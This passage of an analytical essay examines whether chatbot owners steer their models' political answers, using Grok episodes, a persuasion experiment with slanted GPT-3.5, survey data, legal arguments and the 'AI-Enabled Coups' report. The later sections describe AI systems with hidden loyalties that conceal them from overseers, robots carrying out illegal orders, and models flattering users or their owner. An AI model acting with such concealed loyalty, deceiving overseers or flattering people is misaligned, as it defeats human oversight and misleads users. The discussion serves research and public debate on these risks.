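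Other articles described Grok as a machine that had gone wrong. The Ringer (2025) wrote in July that it had "lost its nonexistent mind," and The Straits Times described people trying to work out what had sent it on a "bizarre jag." TechCentral reported concerns that AI chatbots lacked oversight and control.

The two descriptions often appeared together. The Ringer's article also mentioned Musk's history of echoing Nazi content. The newsletter Musk Watch wrote that one of his attempts to move Grok towards his politics had apparently sent it "spiraling into a fugue state," blaming both the owner and the machine.

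These examples show that people used both descriptions, but not which was more common. Finding out would require counting each description in a large sample of coverage, with a rule for articles that contain both. Most of the people who compared chatbots to their owners' newspapers were writing opinion pieces or newsletters, so their articles are a poor guide to ordinary news reports and to what Grok's users concluded.

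### Whether owners can change the answers at will

At least twice, somebody at xAI changed what Grok said within hours by editing text. Newton points out that there are more controlled methods. In 2024, Anthropic located the patterns inside its model Claude that correspond to the Golden Gate Bridge and amplified them. Asked how to spend $10, the altered model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. It was as obsessive as Grok was in May, but Anthropic had intended the obsession and made it public.

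But "at will" is too strong, because Grok's answers often did not match Musk's opinions. In February 2025, Musk posted a screenshot in which Grok appeared to give a very hostile opinion of The Information, a technology news site. Partly because of this, the AI critic Gary Marcus warned that Musk would use Grok to manipulate what people think. By May, in *Has Grok lost its mind and mind-melded with its owner?*, Marcus was no longer sure that Grok had written the answer. Columbia Journalism Review reported that Grok repeatedly called the site "well-regarded" when NBC News tested it.

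The same article describes a study of an earlier version, Grok-2, by Marina Adami of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism. She asked it about the coming German elections, and the great majority of the sources it cited were official websites or mainstream, nonpartisan news organisations. A newspaper owner could replace reporters who kept relying on sources he despised, but Musk would have had to work out which part of Grok's training or software was responsible for its choice of sources.

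In July, Read theorized that Grok had learned to imitate Musk. If so, its answers could resemble his opinions without any order from him. This possibility weakens the claim about control more than it weakens the comparison with newspapers, since journalists also guess what their proprietor would like to read, and the proprietor is still responsible for a paper he could change but doesn't.

Another problem is that some of the later evidence doesn't show whether the owner or the users steered the chatbot. In *Grok is an Epistemic Weapon*, Matthew Kirschenbaum (2026), a professor of AI and English at the University of Virginia, recalls that in November 2025 users asked Grok to compare Musk with various other people. Grok replied that Musk was a better role model than Jesus and would beat Mike Tyson in a boxing match. Musk said that users had tricked Grok, while many others suspected that xAI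 had trained it to flatter him. Kirschenbaum thinks the lesson is the same either way, because the model is open to manipulation. But the difference matters for the claim about owners, because if users can trick Grok into absurd praise of Musk, that shows their power over it rather than his.

Kirschenbaum also mentions the mass shooting at Bondi Beach in Australia, where a Muslim man, Ahmed al-Ahmed, took a rifle from one of the attackers. For several hours, Grok misidentified him to users as Edward Crabtree. A chatbot could make this mistake by repeating a false report it found online, though the mistake may look like anti-Muslim bias. Readers who believe that a chatbot is its owner's mouthpiece may be tempted to treat every error as something the owner wanted.

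### Whether users can see the change

People who buy a newspaper usually know its politics, and everyone who buys that day's edition gets the same articles. A chatbot writes a new answer for each user, mostly in private, and the owner can alter the software overnight without telling anyone. Newton gives the example of ChatGPT, which became extremely flattering in the spring of 2025 after an unannounced update.

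Owner steering has come to light mainly where it was clumsy or public, and Grok's replies on X were both. A more careful owner might steer a chatbot without being noticed. Charlie Warzel and Matteo Wong raise this possibility in a passage that ayjay (2025) quotes. They wrote that no other major chatbot had behaved like Grok, but that any of them "could be subtly tweaked to promote a given viewpoint." The journalist Heather Bryant made much the same point on Bluesky after Grok flattered Musk in November.

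This is a good reason to check other chatbots, but it is not evidence that their owners have slanted them. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, makes a more cautious argument in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026). He says it is hard to know what biases might shape the answers because the companies don't disclose how they train their commercial models or choose sources. DiResta wants companies to disclose when they have adjusted a model in response to the news, a regulator or an executive's decision. This would tell users about changes they could never find by reading the answers.

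### Whether slanted answers persuade

A hidden slant matters more if it changes what people think. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, tested this on 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans. Each participant talked to a randomly assigned liberal, conservative or neutral version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The researchers created the slant by putting hidden instructions before each message, much as an owner could with a system prompt. They told participants they would be talking to an AI but did not mention bias until the end.

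In one experiment, participants learned about two obscure political topics. One was a cause that conservatives tend to support, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to end by divorce. The other was a liberal cause, such as the Lacey Act of 1900, a law against trade in illegally taken wildlife. Participants rated their support on a seven-point scale, exchanged at least three messages with the chatbot, and then rated their support again. Most used the chatbot like a search engine and began by asking what the topic was.

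Democrats who used the conservative version became more favourable to the conservative cause than Democrats who used the neutral one. The coefficient was 0.98 on a logarithmic scale, which means their odds of moving at least a given distance in the conservative direction were about 2.7 times as high (*e*^0.98 ≈ 2.7). The liberal version moved Republicans the other way, with a coefficient of −0.79, which multiplies the odds of a conservative shift by about 0.45.

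The largest effects came when the conservative version discussed the liberal causes. The coefficients were about 1.4 in both parties, which roughly quadruples the odds. On these topics, the liberal version moved people no further than the neutral one, because the neutral version also moved people in both parties to the left. So a chatbot can change people's opinions even when nobody has told it to take a side.

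In the other experiment, participants played a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They wrote a draft budget, got the chatbot's comments, discussed them and submitted a final version. These were the average changes in the share of the budget, in percentage points, for people whose chatbot leaned the other way:

| | Democrats with the conservative version | Republicans with the liberal version |
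|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

Both groups moved more than 8% of the budget towards the other party's priorities. The groups were small, so the figures are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the Democrats' cut to education runs from 2.4 to 9 points. The city was also imaginary, so changing its budget had no real consequences. Nearly half the participants asked the chatbot for its opinion, and some may simply have taken the advice of what seemed to be a helpful assistant.

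The slanted versions differed from the neutral one in what they emphasised, but not noticeably in how they argued. The conservative version talked about citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, and the liberal one about a fairer society. Participants had trouble noticing the slant. Of those who used a slanted version, 54% said afterwards that it was likely or definitely biased, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing between yes and no.

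Fisher and colleagues found no sign that participants who noticed the slant resisted it better than those who didn't, which is a problem for Read's hope that people who know about an owner's meddling will be harder to persuade. The evidence is weak, because the groups were small and the researchers could not randomly decide who would notice. But if the finding holds up, suspicion may do more to make people demand changes from the owner than to protect them while they read. In a few comparisons, participants who said they knew more than most people about AI seemed somewhat less easily swayed, though the researchers treat this as a hypothesis for later work.

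The researchers measured opinions minutes after the conversation and don't know whether the changes lasted. They also picked subjects on which few people had firm views, partly to avoid lasting harm, so the results may not carry over to abortion or the presidency. GPT-3.5 is now a very old model, and a current chatbot could have a quite different effect.

Masnick fears that antisemitic conspiracy theories will seem more normal when they come from Grok, a source that many people treat as authoritative. He doesn't expect this sort of direct persuasion, and doubts that anyone became a Nazi by reading "MechaHitler." The change he fears would be gradual and would affect people who never talked to Grok, so a short experiment with one chatbot could not detect it.

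### How many people ask chatbots about politics

A chatbot can't sway voters who don't use it. Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) reports a survey of 5,273 American adults from mid-October 2026, a few weeks before the midterm elections. About half of adults use chatbots, but only 8% of adults, and 11% of those under 50, said they were using them for information about the elections.

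Most of that 8% wanted to know where the candidates stood or whether something they had heard was true. Two in five, or about 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions on how to vote. Few adults get news from chatbots either. In an earlier Pew Research Center survey, 9% did so often or sometimes, and 75% never did. Mediaite's *Overhyped?* cites another Pew result, that 1% turn first to a chatbot for breaking news, compared with 36% who turn first to their preferred news organisation.

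Suppose 100,000 people vote in a district and 8,000 of them ask chatbots about the election. A quarter of these, 2,000 people, use a chatbot whose owner favours one candidate. Fisher and colleagues cite an estimate by the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan that Fox News, the conservative channel, persuaded 3% to 8% of its viewers to vote Republican. If the chatbot were as persuasive, it would change between 60 and 160 votes. That would decide only a very close race, and a few questions to a chatbot may well have less effect than a television channel that people watch every evening.

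However, the 8% may be too low. In May 2026, the polling firm Change Research found that 15% of registered voters planned to seek political information from chatbots. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) adds that many more were likely to come across AI-written election information in Google's search results. Pew and Change Research asked different questions, and Change Research recruited its respondents through online advertisements and text messages, which might favour people comfortable with technology.

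Surveys of what people ask chatbots also miss those who only read Grok's answers to others. Kirschenbaum considers Grok uniquely dangerous mainly because of this wider audience, even though far fewer people use it than ChatGPT. Users repeatedly ask, "@grok, is this true?" under posts about breaking news on X, and the replies appear in other people's feeds, where they can spread like any other post. Kirschenbaum says X has at least a quarter of a billion daily users. Musk also announced in October 2025 that Grok would read every post on X, more than 100 million a day, to choose what each user sees. This would give him influence over which competing sources people read, which newspaper owners have never had much of.

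Slanted answers could also matter more in elections for minor offices, which newspapers hardly cover. Several voters told NPR that they used chatbots for these races. A voter may know almost nothing about the candidates and see no other account of them, much like Fisher's participants when they first heard of the Lacey Act.

### What a press baron has to answer for

Even if a chatbot's owner resembles a press baron, it is not obvious what should follow. In the United States, a newspaper owner may legally slant the news as much as he likes, but he has to put up with critics, competitors and readers who cancel their subscriptions. Read's call for suspicion and political argument fits this tradition well. Others want more. The blogger Nick Heer replied to Masnick that large central AI systems may be worth keeping under some kind of oversight, and another blogger, manton (2025), sides with Heer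 in *Bias in centralized AI*. Masnick would rather give users control over the values and sources their chatbots rely on.

Governments that see chatbots as their owners' media can also censor them. Techdirt notes that Turkey blocked Grok's content in July 2025 after it generated insults about President Erdoğan, as an intolerant government might block a foreign newspaper.

The comparison probably understates the owner's power in one respect. A critic can buy a newspaper and quote it, and the editor can't deny what is on the page. If steering becomes as personal as Newton expects, an owner could give slanted answers only to users who seem persuadable, and a critic who asked the same question would get a harmless reply.

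The suspicion Read recommends also depends on people knowing which medium they are using. Kirschenbaum suspects that Grok is one of the cruder examples of owner steering, and asks readers to imagine a doctor's diagnostic software that someone has tuned to an insurance company's model of health. Patients who have never heard of the software can't be sceptical of it, so doctors or regulators would have to be.

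In another respect, the comparison overstates the owner's role in what a chatbot says. A newspaper is written by journalists its proprietor pays, whereas a chatbot learns mostly from text by people who have never worked for its owner. Kirschenbaum mentions a group of scholars, among them Henry Farrell and Alison Gopnik, who class language models with printing presses and libraries as "cultural technologies." A library's owner can remove some books and display others prominently, but most of what visitors read there was written by other people. DeepSeek and Grok resemble libraries at least as much as newspapers, since the models still contain much that their owners would rather not hear.

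### Kreuder's argument from domination

The philosopher Nicholas Kreuder's argument in *Grok, Is This True?* (2025) does not depend on how many people a slanted chatbot persuades. It starts from what philosophers call republican freedom, which people have when their prospects aren't subject to someone else's whims.

His example is a student who wants to go to medical school but can't afford it or get financial aid. A rich uncle offers to pay, but he is vengeful and unpredictable and has turned on relatives who displeased him. The student accepts and can become a doctor, but now has to worry about what the uncle might dislike. Even if the uncle pays every bill, he dominates the student, because he could stop at any time.

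Kreuder thinks people who rely on chatbots are in a similar position. The owner can change the prompt at any moment for any reason, so what users believe and can find out depends on the owner's preferences. This reduces their freedom even if the owner never misleads anyone. Kreuder objects to the mere possibility that any chatbot could be quietly slanted, though that possibility is weak evidence that some owner has done it.

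Kreuder treats Grok's searches for Musk's opinions as a sign that somebody had altered it to suit Musk, although xAI probably never told it to run them. This doesn't undermine his argument, which requires only that the owner has the power to make such a change. His case about dependence is weaker. He cites an MIT study in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed weaker brain connectivity and remembered less of what they had written, and he infers that people will come to need the chatbots they now use for convenience. But forgetting one's own essay is quite different from being unable to look something up elsewhere.

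One could also object that the argument applies equally to newspapers, search engines and encyclopedias. They can all change the information they give people, yet few readers feel that an encyclopedia's editors dominate them. Kreuder would presumably reply that chatbots adapt to each user and can change at any moment, while a book stays the same. That distinguishes a chatbot from a book but hardly from a newspaper, which is different every day. He could accept this and say that the owner of the only newspaper in a town also dominates its readers.

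The word "only" matters there, and in the story of the uncle too, where Kreuder stipulates that the student has no other way to pay. If three other uncles offered the money, the first could still be cruel, but the student could leave him. Kreuder's argument is therefore more convincing about a patient whose doctor relies on a single diagnostic system than about someone on X, who can put the same question to another company's chatbot within a minute.

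## The view that owners may steer if users can choose

The main defence of owner steering starts from the fact that people who can easily switch to a rival chatbot depend less on any one owner. Its supporters say that no chatbot is neutral, because each one reflects its maker's choices in training. Those choices usually produce a chatbot that leans left, so an owner who pushes a chatbot to the right is replacing one slant with another. If the owner does this openly, users can allow for it, which is harder with a chatbot that claims to have no opinions. Supporters also argue that several chatbots with different slants protect people better than one approved standard would, because the standard would reflect its writers' opinions and users couldn't avoid them by switching.

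### Grok as a correction

In April 2026, xAI sued to block a Colorado law against discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. The company warns in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) that "whoever owns or aligns the dominant models can quietly alter what counts as 'truth.'" Musk's critics raise much the same concern about him. xAI responds that its rivals favour what they consider politically correct, while Grok looks at all the available information and follows the evidence.

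The first half of this argument has some support. eWeek's *Elon Musk’s AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* cites studies in which most major chatbots leaned left. Researchers attribute the lean to training text from around the world and to training that rewards "kind and fair" answers. But this lean doesn't show that Grok's answers are closer to the truth, since a correction can go too far or replace one mistake with another.

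Some of the complaint's examples are stronger than others. Gemini's pictures of the Founding Fathers are a fair example. Another comes from a Crime Prevention Research Center survey, in which only Grok and one other chatbot denied that a complete ban on guns or handguns had lowered the murder rate in some countries. Grok cited studies of Australia, Japan and Venezuela, but whether it was right depends on how good those studies are.

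In the oddest example, a blogger told four chatbots that he needed gas for his car from a station 100 feet away and asked whether to walk or drive. Only Grok correctly answered that he should drive, since the car has to be at the station to be filled. xAI suggests that the others have "some form of eco-bias," but they more likely missed the point of the question, especially as the blogger had demanded a one-word reply. Grok's politics therefore probably don't explain its better answer.

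### The promotion of Grok 4.20

Musk made the same case more bluntly when xAI began releasing a test version of Grok 4.20 in February 2026. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Calls Other AI Platforms 'Weak Sauce'* reproduces his post of 17 February, in which he called the model "BASED" and "the only AI that doesn't equivocate when asked if America is on stolen land." In his screenshots, Grok said no and Gemini called the matter complex. ChatGPT's short answer was yes and Claude also ended up at yes, so both had answered the question, though not as Musk wanted.

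*Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform* (Miller, 2026) describes other comparisons that Musk and his supporters shared. Each was a single screenshot chosen by people who liked the result. When someone asked for a yes or no on whether President Trump was racist, Grok answered no and the other three didn't give either answer. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Grok answered that Trump had been right to authorise the strike, ChatGPT answered that he had not, and the other two didn't take a side.

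An xAI spokesperson told Fox News that the company's own model, Grok 4.20, was "the only non-woke AI in existence." OpenAI replied that, by its own assessment, fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses showed detectable political bias.

The one-word answers that Musk advertised also fit poorly with xAI's published instructions for the previous version, Grok 4.1. Those instructions let Grok ignore a user's demand for a certain format when answering a subjective political question, and give a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint" instead. Under that rule, Grok could have declined to say yes or no, much as its rivals did. xAI may have changed the rule for Grok 4.20, or the model may not have used the permission.

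After the July 2025 episode, Aaron Snoswell, who studies AI accountability at Queensland University of Technology, considered the claim that open bias is more honest. In *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?*, he concludes that Musk's approach is both more honest than his competitors', because people can see his influence, and more deceptive, because he claims to be objective. Users of a chatbot sold as conservative would know what bias to allow for. Musk tells Grok's users that it is guided only by evidence and reason, so anyone who believes him sees no need to allow for bias. His posts make the direction of his steering fairly obvious to people who follow him, but that is a by-product of his fame, and most owners say much less in public.

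### The pluralist argument

The most careful argument for variety comes from researchers who don't sell chatbots. Jillian Fisher, who led the experiment in which slanted chatbots changed people's imaginary city budgets, later wrote *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* with political scientists and computer scientists (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025). The paper argues that a moderate answer is also a political position, and that saying nothing tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. Even a developer who wanted to be neutral would be working with slanted training text and human ratings.

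*Apolitical Intelligence?* (2023) audits Delphi, a model that makes moral judgements, and argues that a show of neutrality often hides assumptions about which biases are acceptable. It discusses an alternative in which national law would set some fixed limits, each provider would choose an ideology within them, and users could then adjust the result.

Fisher and colleagues don't conclude that anything goes. They think neutrality comes in degrees and offer eight ways of getting closer to it, including refusing to answer, presenting all reasonable views, and labelling a biased answer as biased. One of the eight, "neutrality through diversity," applies to the whole market. If *M*₁(*x*) to *M*ₙ(*x*) are the answers of *n* chatbots to a question *x*, the market is approximately neutral on that question when

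Var(*M*₁(*x*), …, *M*ₙ(*x*)) > *k*,

where Var is the variance, a measure of how widely the answers spread, and *k* is a chosen threshold.

Suppose we score answers about a flat tax from −2 (strongly against) to +2 (strongly in favour), and four chatbots all score −1, so the variance is zero. If one owner steers his chatbot to +2, the variance rises to about 1.7. By this measure, he has made the market more neutral, although he has made his own chatbot more extreme. The researchers believed in 2025 that most models had a liberal bias and that the market needed more variety, so their framework gives Musk's project some support.

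But the formula doesn't account for how many people use each chatbot. If only 5% of people use the steered chatbot, the average answer that people read moves from −1 to −0.85, and most of them see no difference. The formula also doesn't measure accuracy, so a market with one truthful chatbot and one dishonest one can score higher than a market with two truthful ones. The researchers acknowledge that variety could spread misinformation, and that the approach works only if people know each system's slant, which at present they mostly don't.

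### Steering as editorial judgement

American companies also have a legal argument that deciding how a chatbot answers is like editing a newspaper. The First Amendment to the US Constitution prevents the government from controlling what newspapers print. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a majority of the Supreme Court wrote that it also protects a social network's choices about which posts to show. *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (Barthold, 2026) extends this to AI companies, which choose training data, decide what to reward in training and set limits on the answers. Barthold, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, concedes that the Court didn't strictly need the part about social networks' choices to decide *Moody*.

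xAI makes the same argument with a basketball example. A developer from Oklahoma City who dislikes the Denver Nuggets could train a model on selected data until it names Oklahoma City's Shai Gilgeous-Alexander as the best player instead of Denver's Nikola Jokić. This is owner steering, described in court by an owner who regards it as a constitutional right.

One difficulty is that no editor reads a chatbot's answers before users do. Barthold replies by citing a 1995 case about a Boston parade whose organisers let nearly everybody march and didn't edit the marchers' messages. The Supreme Court still treated the parade as the organisers' own expression and let them exclude a gay group.

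Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who wrote separately in *Moody*, was less sure about AI. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Four Justices in Netchoice Flag Question Whether First Amendment Protects AI-Curated Materials* quotes her reasoning. She wrote that when owners decide to remove posts promoting a candidate and use an algorithm to find them, the algorithm is carrying out their choice, so the Constitution protects it. She doubted that any person makes the choice when owners instead tell an AI to remove whatever is "hateful" and leave it to work out what that means.

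Her distinction is awkward for Grok's critics, because it gives an owner a stronger claim to constitutional protection the more deliberately he steers. The February 2025 instruction to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump looks like her first case, since a person picked the opinion and the machine applied it. The "MechaHitler" replies look more like her second, and xAI itself called them an accident.

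The law professor Peter Salib rejects the comparison with editors in *AI outputs are not protected speech* (2024). He argues that companies build general chatbots to say almost anything, not to deliver their own message, and worries that protecting the output as speech would stop lawmakers from passing safety rules. In *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, Volokh (2024) answers that companies still train their models towards some kinds of content and away from others. He thinks the companies would also remain liable for defamation.

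Volokh and Barthold both think readers' rights are a stronger ground for protecting chatbots' output than the companies' rights. In 1965, the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made Americans return a postcard before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. If people have a right to read that propaganda, it is hard to see why they would have no right to read what Grok writes. This argument suits the pluralist view because it rests on what users may choose to read. But the First Amendment protects users only from the government, so it doesn't stop an owner from quietly removing something from his chatbot's answers, which also limits what they can read.

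No court has resolved the question. Lyons's *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (2026) notes that the first judge to face it was "not prepared" to hold that a chatbot's output is speech, and the parties then settled. The Colorado case may not resolve it either. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that the court suspended enforcement in April until it could rule on xAI's request. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced the law with a narrower one on 14 May, before any such ruling, and describes xAI's challenge as still pending.

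### Whether users really can choose

Even if owners have a right to steer, the defence depends on users being able to choose, and they can't choose sensibly among slants they don't know about. xAI has published Grok's prompts, which is more than many companies do, but it is fighting a California law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, calls the law modest on its face. xAI says the law exposes trade secrets and compels speech. Simpson (2026) recounts in *xAI v. Bonta* that a federal judge refused to suspend the law and xAI appealed.

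A defender could say that users don't need official disclosures because anyone can put the same question to four chatbots, as Musk's supporters did. Such comparisons work for a blunt question about stolen land, but they work badly when the slant comes from facts an answer leaves out. Fisher and colleagues propose a "Political Nutrition Label" that would describe a model's leanings on economic and social issues separately, though they leave open who should write it. Knowing about a slant may not be enough to resist it, as Fisher's budget experiment suggested.

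Grok's place inside X raises a different problem. People who tag Grok have chosen to ask it, but everyone else reading the thread sees the answer too. They could leave X, but losing the people they follow there is a lot to give up to avoid a chatbot. News outlets also reach people who didn't choose them, as when a bar shows one news channel all day, but the customers can at least see which channel it is.

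In many cases the person affected never sees the chatbot. xAI says employers can use Grok to screen résumés, mortgage brokers to run fraud checks, and healthcare providers to draft discharge summaries. A job applicant can't choose a chatbot with a different slant to do the screening. Barthold points out that using a model to discriminate by race in hiring is already illegal. But that protection comes from the law, not from competition among chatbots, and it doesn't cover every slant that might count against somebody.

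Competition also helps little where a government dictates every company's answers, as China's does on many political subjects. Pluralists can fairly reply that this supports their view, because it shows how an approved standard works in practice. Barthold compares a state-controlled model to a Soviet library whose histories the authorities keep replacing, and he asks both American parties to imagine their opponents writing the rules.

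Governments can also use gentler methods, such as choosing which models they buy. Barthold thinks the 2025 order against "woke AI" might be constitutional because it covers only models that the federal government uses. But a company that wants government contracts may not want to maintain a second version for everyone else. If several companies make the same choice, the government's preferences could narrow the range of models available to the public. The defence of owner steering therefore depends on limits on the state that owners can't impose themselves.

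Few people can answer a slanted chatbot by building their own, because even a small model can cost millions of dollars to train and a leading one costs far more. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument about broadcasting in 1969, when it let the government require balanced coverage because frequencies were limited. Barthold calls that reasoning "poppycock" and notes that the Court refused to extend it to newspapers five years later. He also rejects any attempt by the state to arrange the right mix of opinions. Fisher and colleagues are more open to government policies that promote competition, which wouldn't require anyone to decide how chatbots should answer.

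### Models that others can retrain

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are the best reply to the worry about cost, because someone who dislikes a model's politics can change them without building a new model. Perplexity's version of DeepSeek's R1 shows that this can work even when a government wanted the slant. Fisher and colleagues mention a cheaper technique that trains only a small percentage of a model's weights, which could make it practical to give each user a personal version. xAI itself released Grok-1 openly in March 2024.

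This helps the pluralist argument considerably, but it has drawbacks. A chatbot that matches each user's opinions may reinforce them. Open models may also have weaker safeguards. When Fisher and colleagues put 30 highly harmful political questions to several models, GPT-4o refused them all, while Meta's open Llama 3.3 engaged with 30% and R1 with 83%. The researchers suspect that closed models have extra filters, which someone running a downloaded open model can leave out.

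A retrained model also keeps whatever its new owner didn't think to change, and the retraining can shift its answers on unrelated subjects. Its users also have to trust the new owner, who may be less well known than Musk and face less scrutiny. Retraining remains an option only as long as companies keep giving away models worth retraining.

Even so, an owner has a reason to be careful with users who could move to a retrained rival. He has less reason to worry about people who see his chatbot's replies in someone else's thread on X, because running a better model on their own computers won't change what appears there.

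## The view that owner steering foreshadows AI-enabled seizures of power

Some researchers worry less about what a steered chatbot tells its users than about what steered AI could do inside a government or a military, because people who dislike Grok can use another chatbot but can't choose another army. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research institute that works on AI strategy. It was published on 15 April 2025, two months after somebody told Grok to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump, and a month before Grok lectured users about South Africa.

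The report concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts at skills useful for taking power, such as designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers. It described such AI as far beyond anything that existed at the time, though many researchers and industry leaders thought it could plausibly arrive within five or ten years.

### Why coups need so many people

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but hardly any were in mature democracies. In episode 46 of AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, Davidson uses a theory from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how coups work. Soldiers don't want to fight their comrades, so most join whichever side they expect to win. The plotters therefore try to make their victory look settled. They capture a radio station and announce that the generals support them, and the announcement becomes more believable when nobody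 contradicts it. A tenth of an army can win this way even if most of the rest prefer the old government, because they don't dare ask one another what they think.

The same logic protects a stable democracy. American soldiers are loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be loyal too, so a president who ordered a coup could expect them to refuse. Plotters who succeed still need people to run the country. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that eventually gave up power because so much of society was dissatisfied with it.

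AI could remove these checks by replacing the people who might refuse. Robot soldiers would obey whomever their makers had chosen, and strikes would achieve little if the new ruler could replace the strikers with machines. He could later replace his own supporters too. Davidson thinks that control of 10% of the robots could be enough if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

### Loyal systems and exclusive access

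The report names three developments that would make a coup easier. One is overt loyalty, an AI system's open disposition to serve a particular person or group. (The report's term is "singular" loyalty.) Suppose a country close to war buys robot soldiers in a hurry. The head of state insists that they obey him, since he is the commander-in-chief. The engineers train them to follow both the law and his orders, without settling which comes first. When he later gives an illegal order, some of the robots carry it out.

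Nobody in this scenario hides anything. Davidson isn't sure that American law would forbid such an army. The Constitution clearly aims to limit the president's control of the military, but its framers did not have robots in mind.

Hidden loyalty is the same disposition concealed from users and overseers. The authors call it "secret" loyalty and compare an AI that has it to a human spy. They worry most about loyalty to the head of a leading AI company, although the beneficiary could also be a government official, a senior employee or a foreign state. If AI systems come to do most of the work of building their successors, a loyalty that begins inside one company might eventually reach the military.

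The last development is exclusive access, where a few people have much better AI than everyone else. Training costs are rising, and AI that can do AI research might turn a small lead into a large one. A company's chief executive might also have access to systems that most of the staff can't use. Someone with this access could get superhuman advice on political strategy, break into military computers, or develop weapons without engineers who might report the work.

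In one of the report's imaginary scenarios, all three happen together. Dr Nathan Reeves, who runs the US government's centralised AI project, replaces his researchers with AI that openly answers to him. He then uses it to give all later systems a hidden loyalty to himself. Eventually, combat robots surround the White House on his orders. But a president with an openly loyal robot army would need neither secrecy nor better AI than anyone else's.

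### What Davidson and others infer from Grok

The report's case rests mainly on the history of coups and on forecasts about AI. Davidson brought up Grok in the podcast, when the host, Daniel Filan, asked how likely an AI-enabled coup was in the United States. Davidson said 10%, a figure he called "very made up." He reasoned partly that the heads of AI companies will probably use AI to gain a bit more power when they can. As evidence, he said that Musk was "altering Grok's prompts to make it promote political views that he likes."

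He inferred nothing more from Grok. He added that an executive might never do anything as egregious as creating a hidden loyalty, and that the plan might fail if one did. He illustrated his estimate with two uncertain steps, each with a 40% chance, which gives 16% for both. He then wondered whether 10% was too low, since a coup could come from a company or from the government.

Davidson is more confident about Musk's role in May 2025 than the evidence justifies. His description fits July better, because xAI never disowned the lines it added then. His argument requires only that the head of an AI company used the influence he had, and the July events support that reasonably well.

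In *Make The Prompt Public*, written soon after the May episode, forecasters at the AI Futures Project connected Grok to the concentration of power. They found the replies about South Africa comical, but the February instruction worried them more because it suppressed criticism of the owner. They imagined a later Grok that guided people towards pro-Musk opinions so naturally that nobody could prove it.

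The forecasters then turn to AI far more capable than people, which might gain near-complete control of the economy and of what people learn about the world. The group runs war games about such a future, and the outcome sometimes depends on the model specification, the document that sets out how a company's AI should behave. The specification might require the AI to obey the chief executive in everything, or only when his orders are legal and ethical and go through normal company procedures. The forecasters conclude that companies should publish their specifications and prompts so that outsiders can object in time. They don't claim that Grok's behaviour makes a coup by xAI likely.

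### From slanted answers to an AI that acts

People at xAI have deliberately slanted Grok's answers at least once, in July, and probably more often. Getting from there to a coup takes several more steps, and Grok's record supports some of them better than others.

The next step is a model that favours its owner even in situations that nobody has given it instructions about. If Musk fell out with xAI's other shareholders, for example, such a model would give them worse advice than it gave him. Nothing in the Grok episodes tested this. Repeating Musk's opinions about South Africa would not necessarily benefit him. The February instruction did serve his interests, but only on one subject, and a user soon got around it. The closest case is Grok 4 searching for Musk's views, which xAI said it had not intended and told the model to stop doing. Grok therefore offers slight evidence that a model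 can come to favour its owner, but no evidence that xAI knows how to make one reliably loyal.

Grok's record mostly counts against the step from favouring an owner to concealing that loyalty. xAI staff did keep the February instruction from users until one of them found it. But a model with a hidden loyalty would have to conceal it itself, even when questioned, and Grok readily repeated its system prompt to people who asked. Its fixation on South Africa in May was visible to thousands of people and lasted only "a few hours," according to 404 Media.

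Careful changes, however, would not appear in the public record. Suppose the owners of all the major chatbots make 20 politically motivated changes to their prompts in one year, 3 clumsy and 17 careful. If users notice only the 3 clumsy ones, the public will know exactly what it would have known if the other 17 had never happened. We therefore can't infer from the Grok episodes how common quiet steering is.

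There are other reasons to doubt that anyone had created a serious hidden loyalty by 2025. According to the report, it would be very difficult to put one into a prominent system without anyone noticing. Davidson points out that AI models were still erratic, that employees might run their own checks, and that a company would have records of its training data. Somebody could also invent a better test five years later and run it on a stored copy of the model. He expects concealment to become easier as AI takes over the work of employees who might notice. These obstacles protect mainly against an elaborate loyalty in a model's weights, and much less against an extra sentence in a system prompt, which a single employee may be able to add.

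Grok's record offers no evidence for the final step, in which a model uses real power on its owner's behalf. In all the episodes, Grok only searched and wrote text. Davidson doesn't expect anyone to put a general-purpose model directly in charge of an army's drones. He expects hundreds of specialised systems, and contractors and security staff who already worry about Chinese infiltration would examine them. A company that wanted control over all this equipment would have to build loyalty to itself into every important part, and he thinks that may be impossible.

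Another obstacle, Filan argued, is that a chief executive who has made an AI that can hide its aims should wonder whether it is also hiding something from him. Even if he is 95% sure of its loyalty, he is taking a 5% chance of handing power to a machine with aims of its own, and he probably has a comfortable life to lose. Davidson replied that a company releasing its AI widely has already accepted some of this kind of risk, and that making the AI loyal to the executive might not increase it much. He agreed that executives who took misalignment seriously would hesitate.

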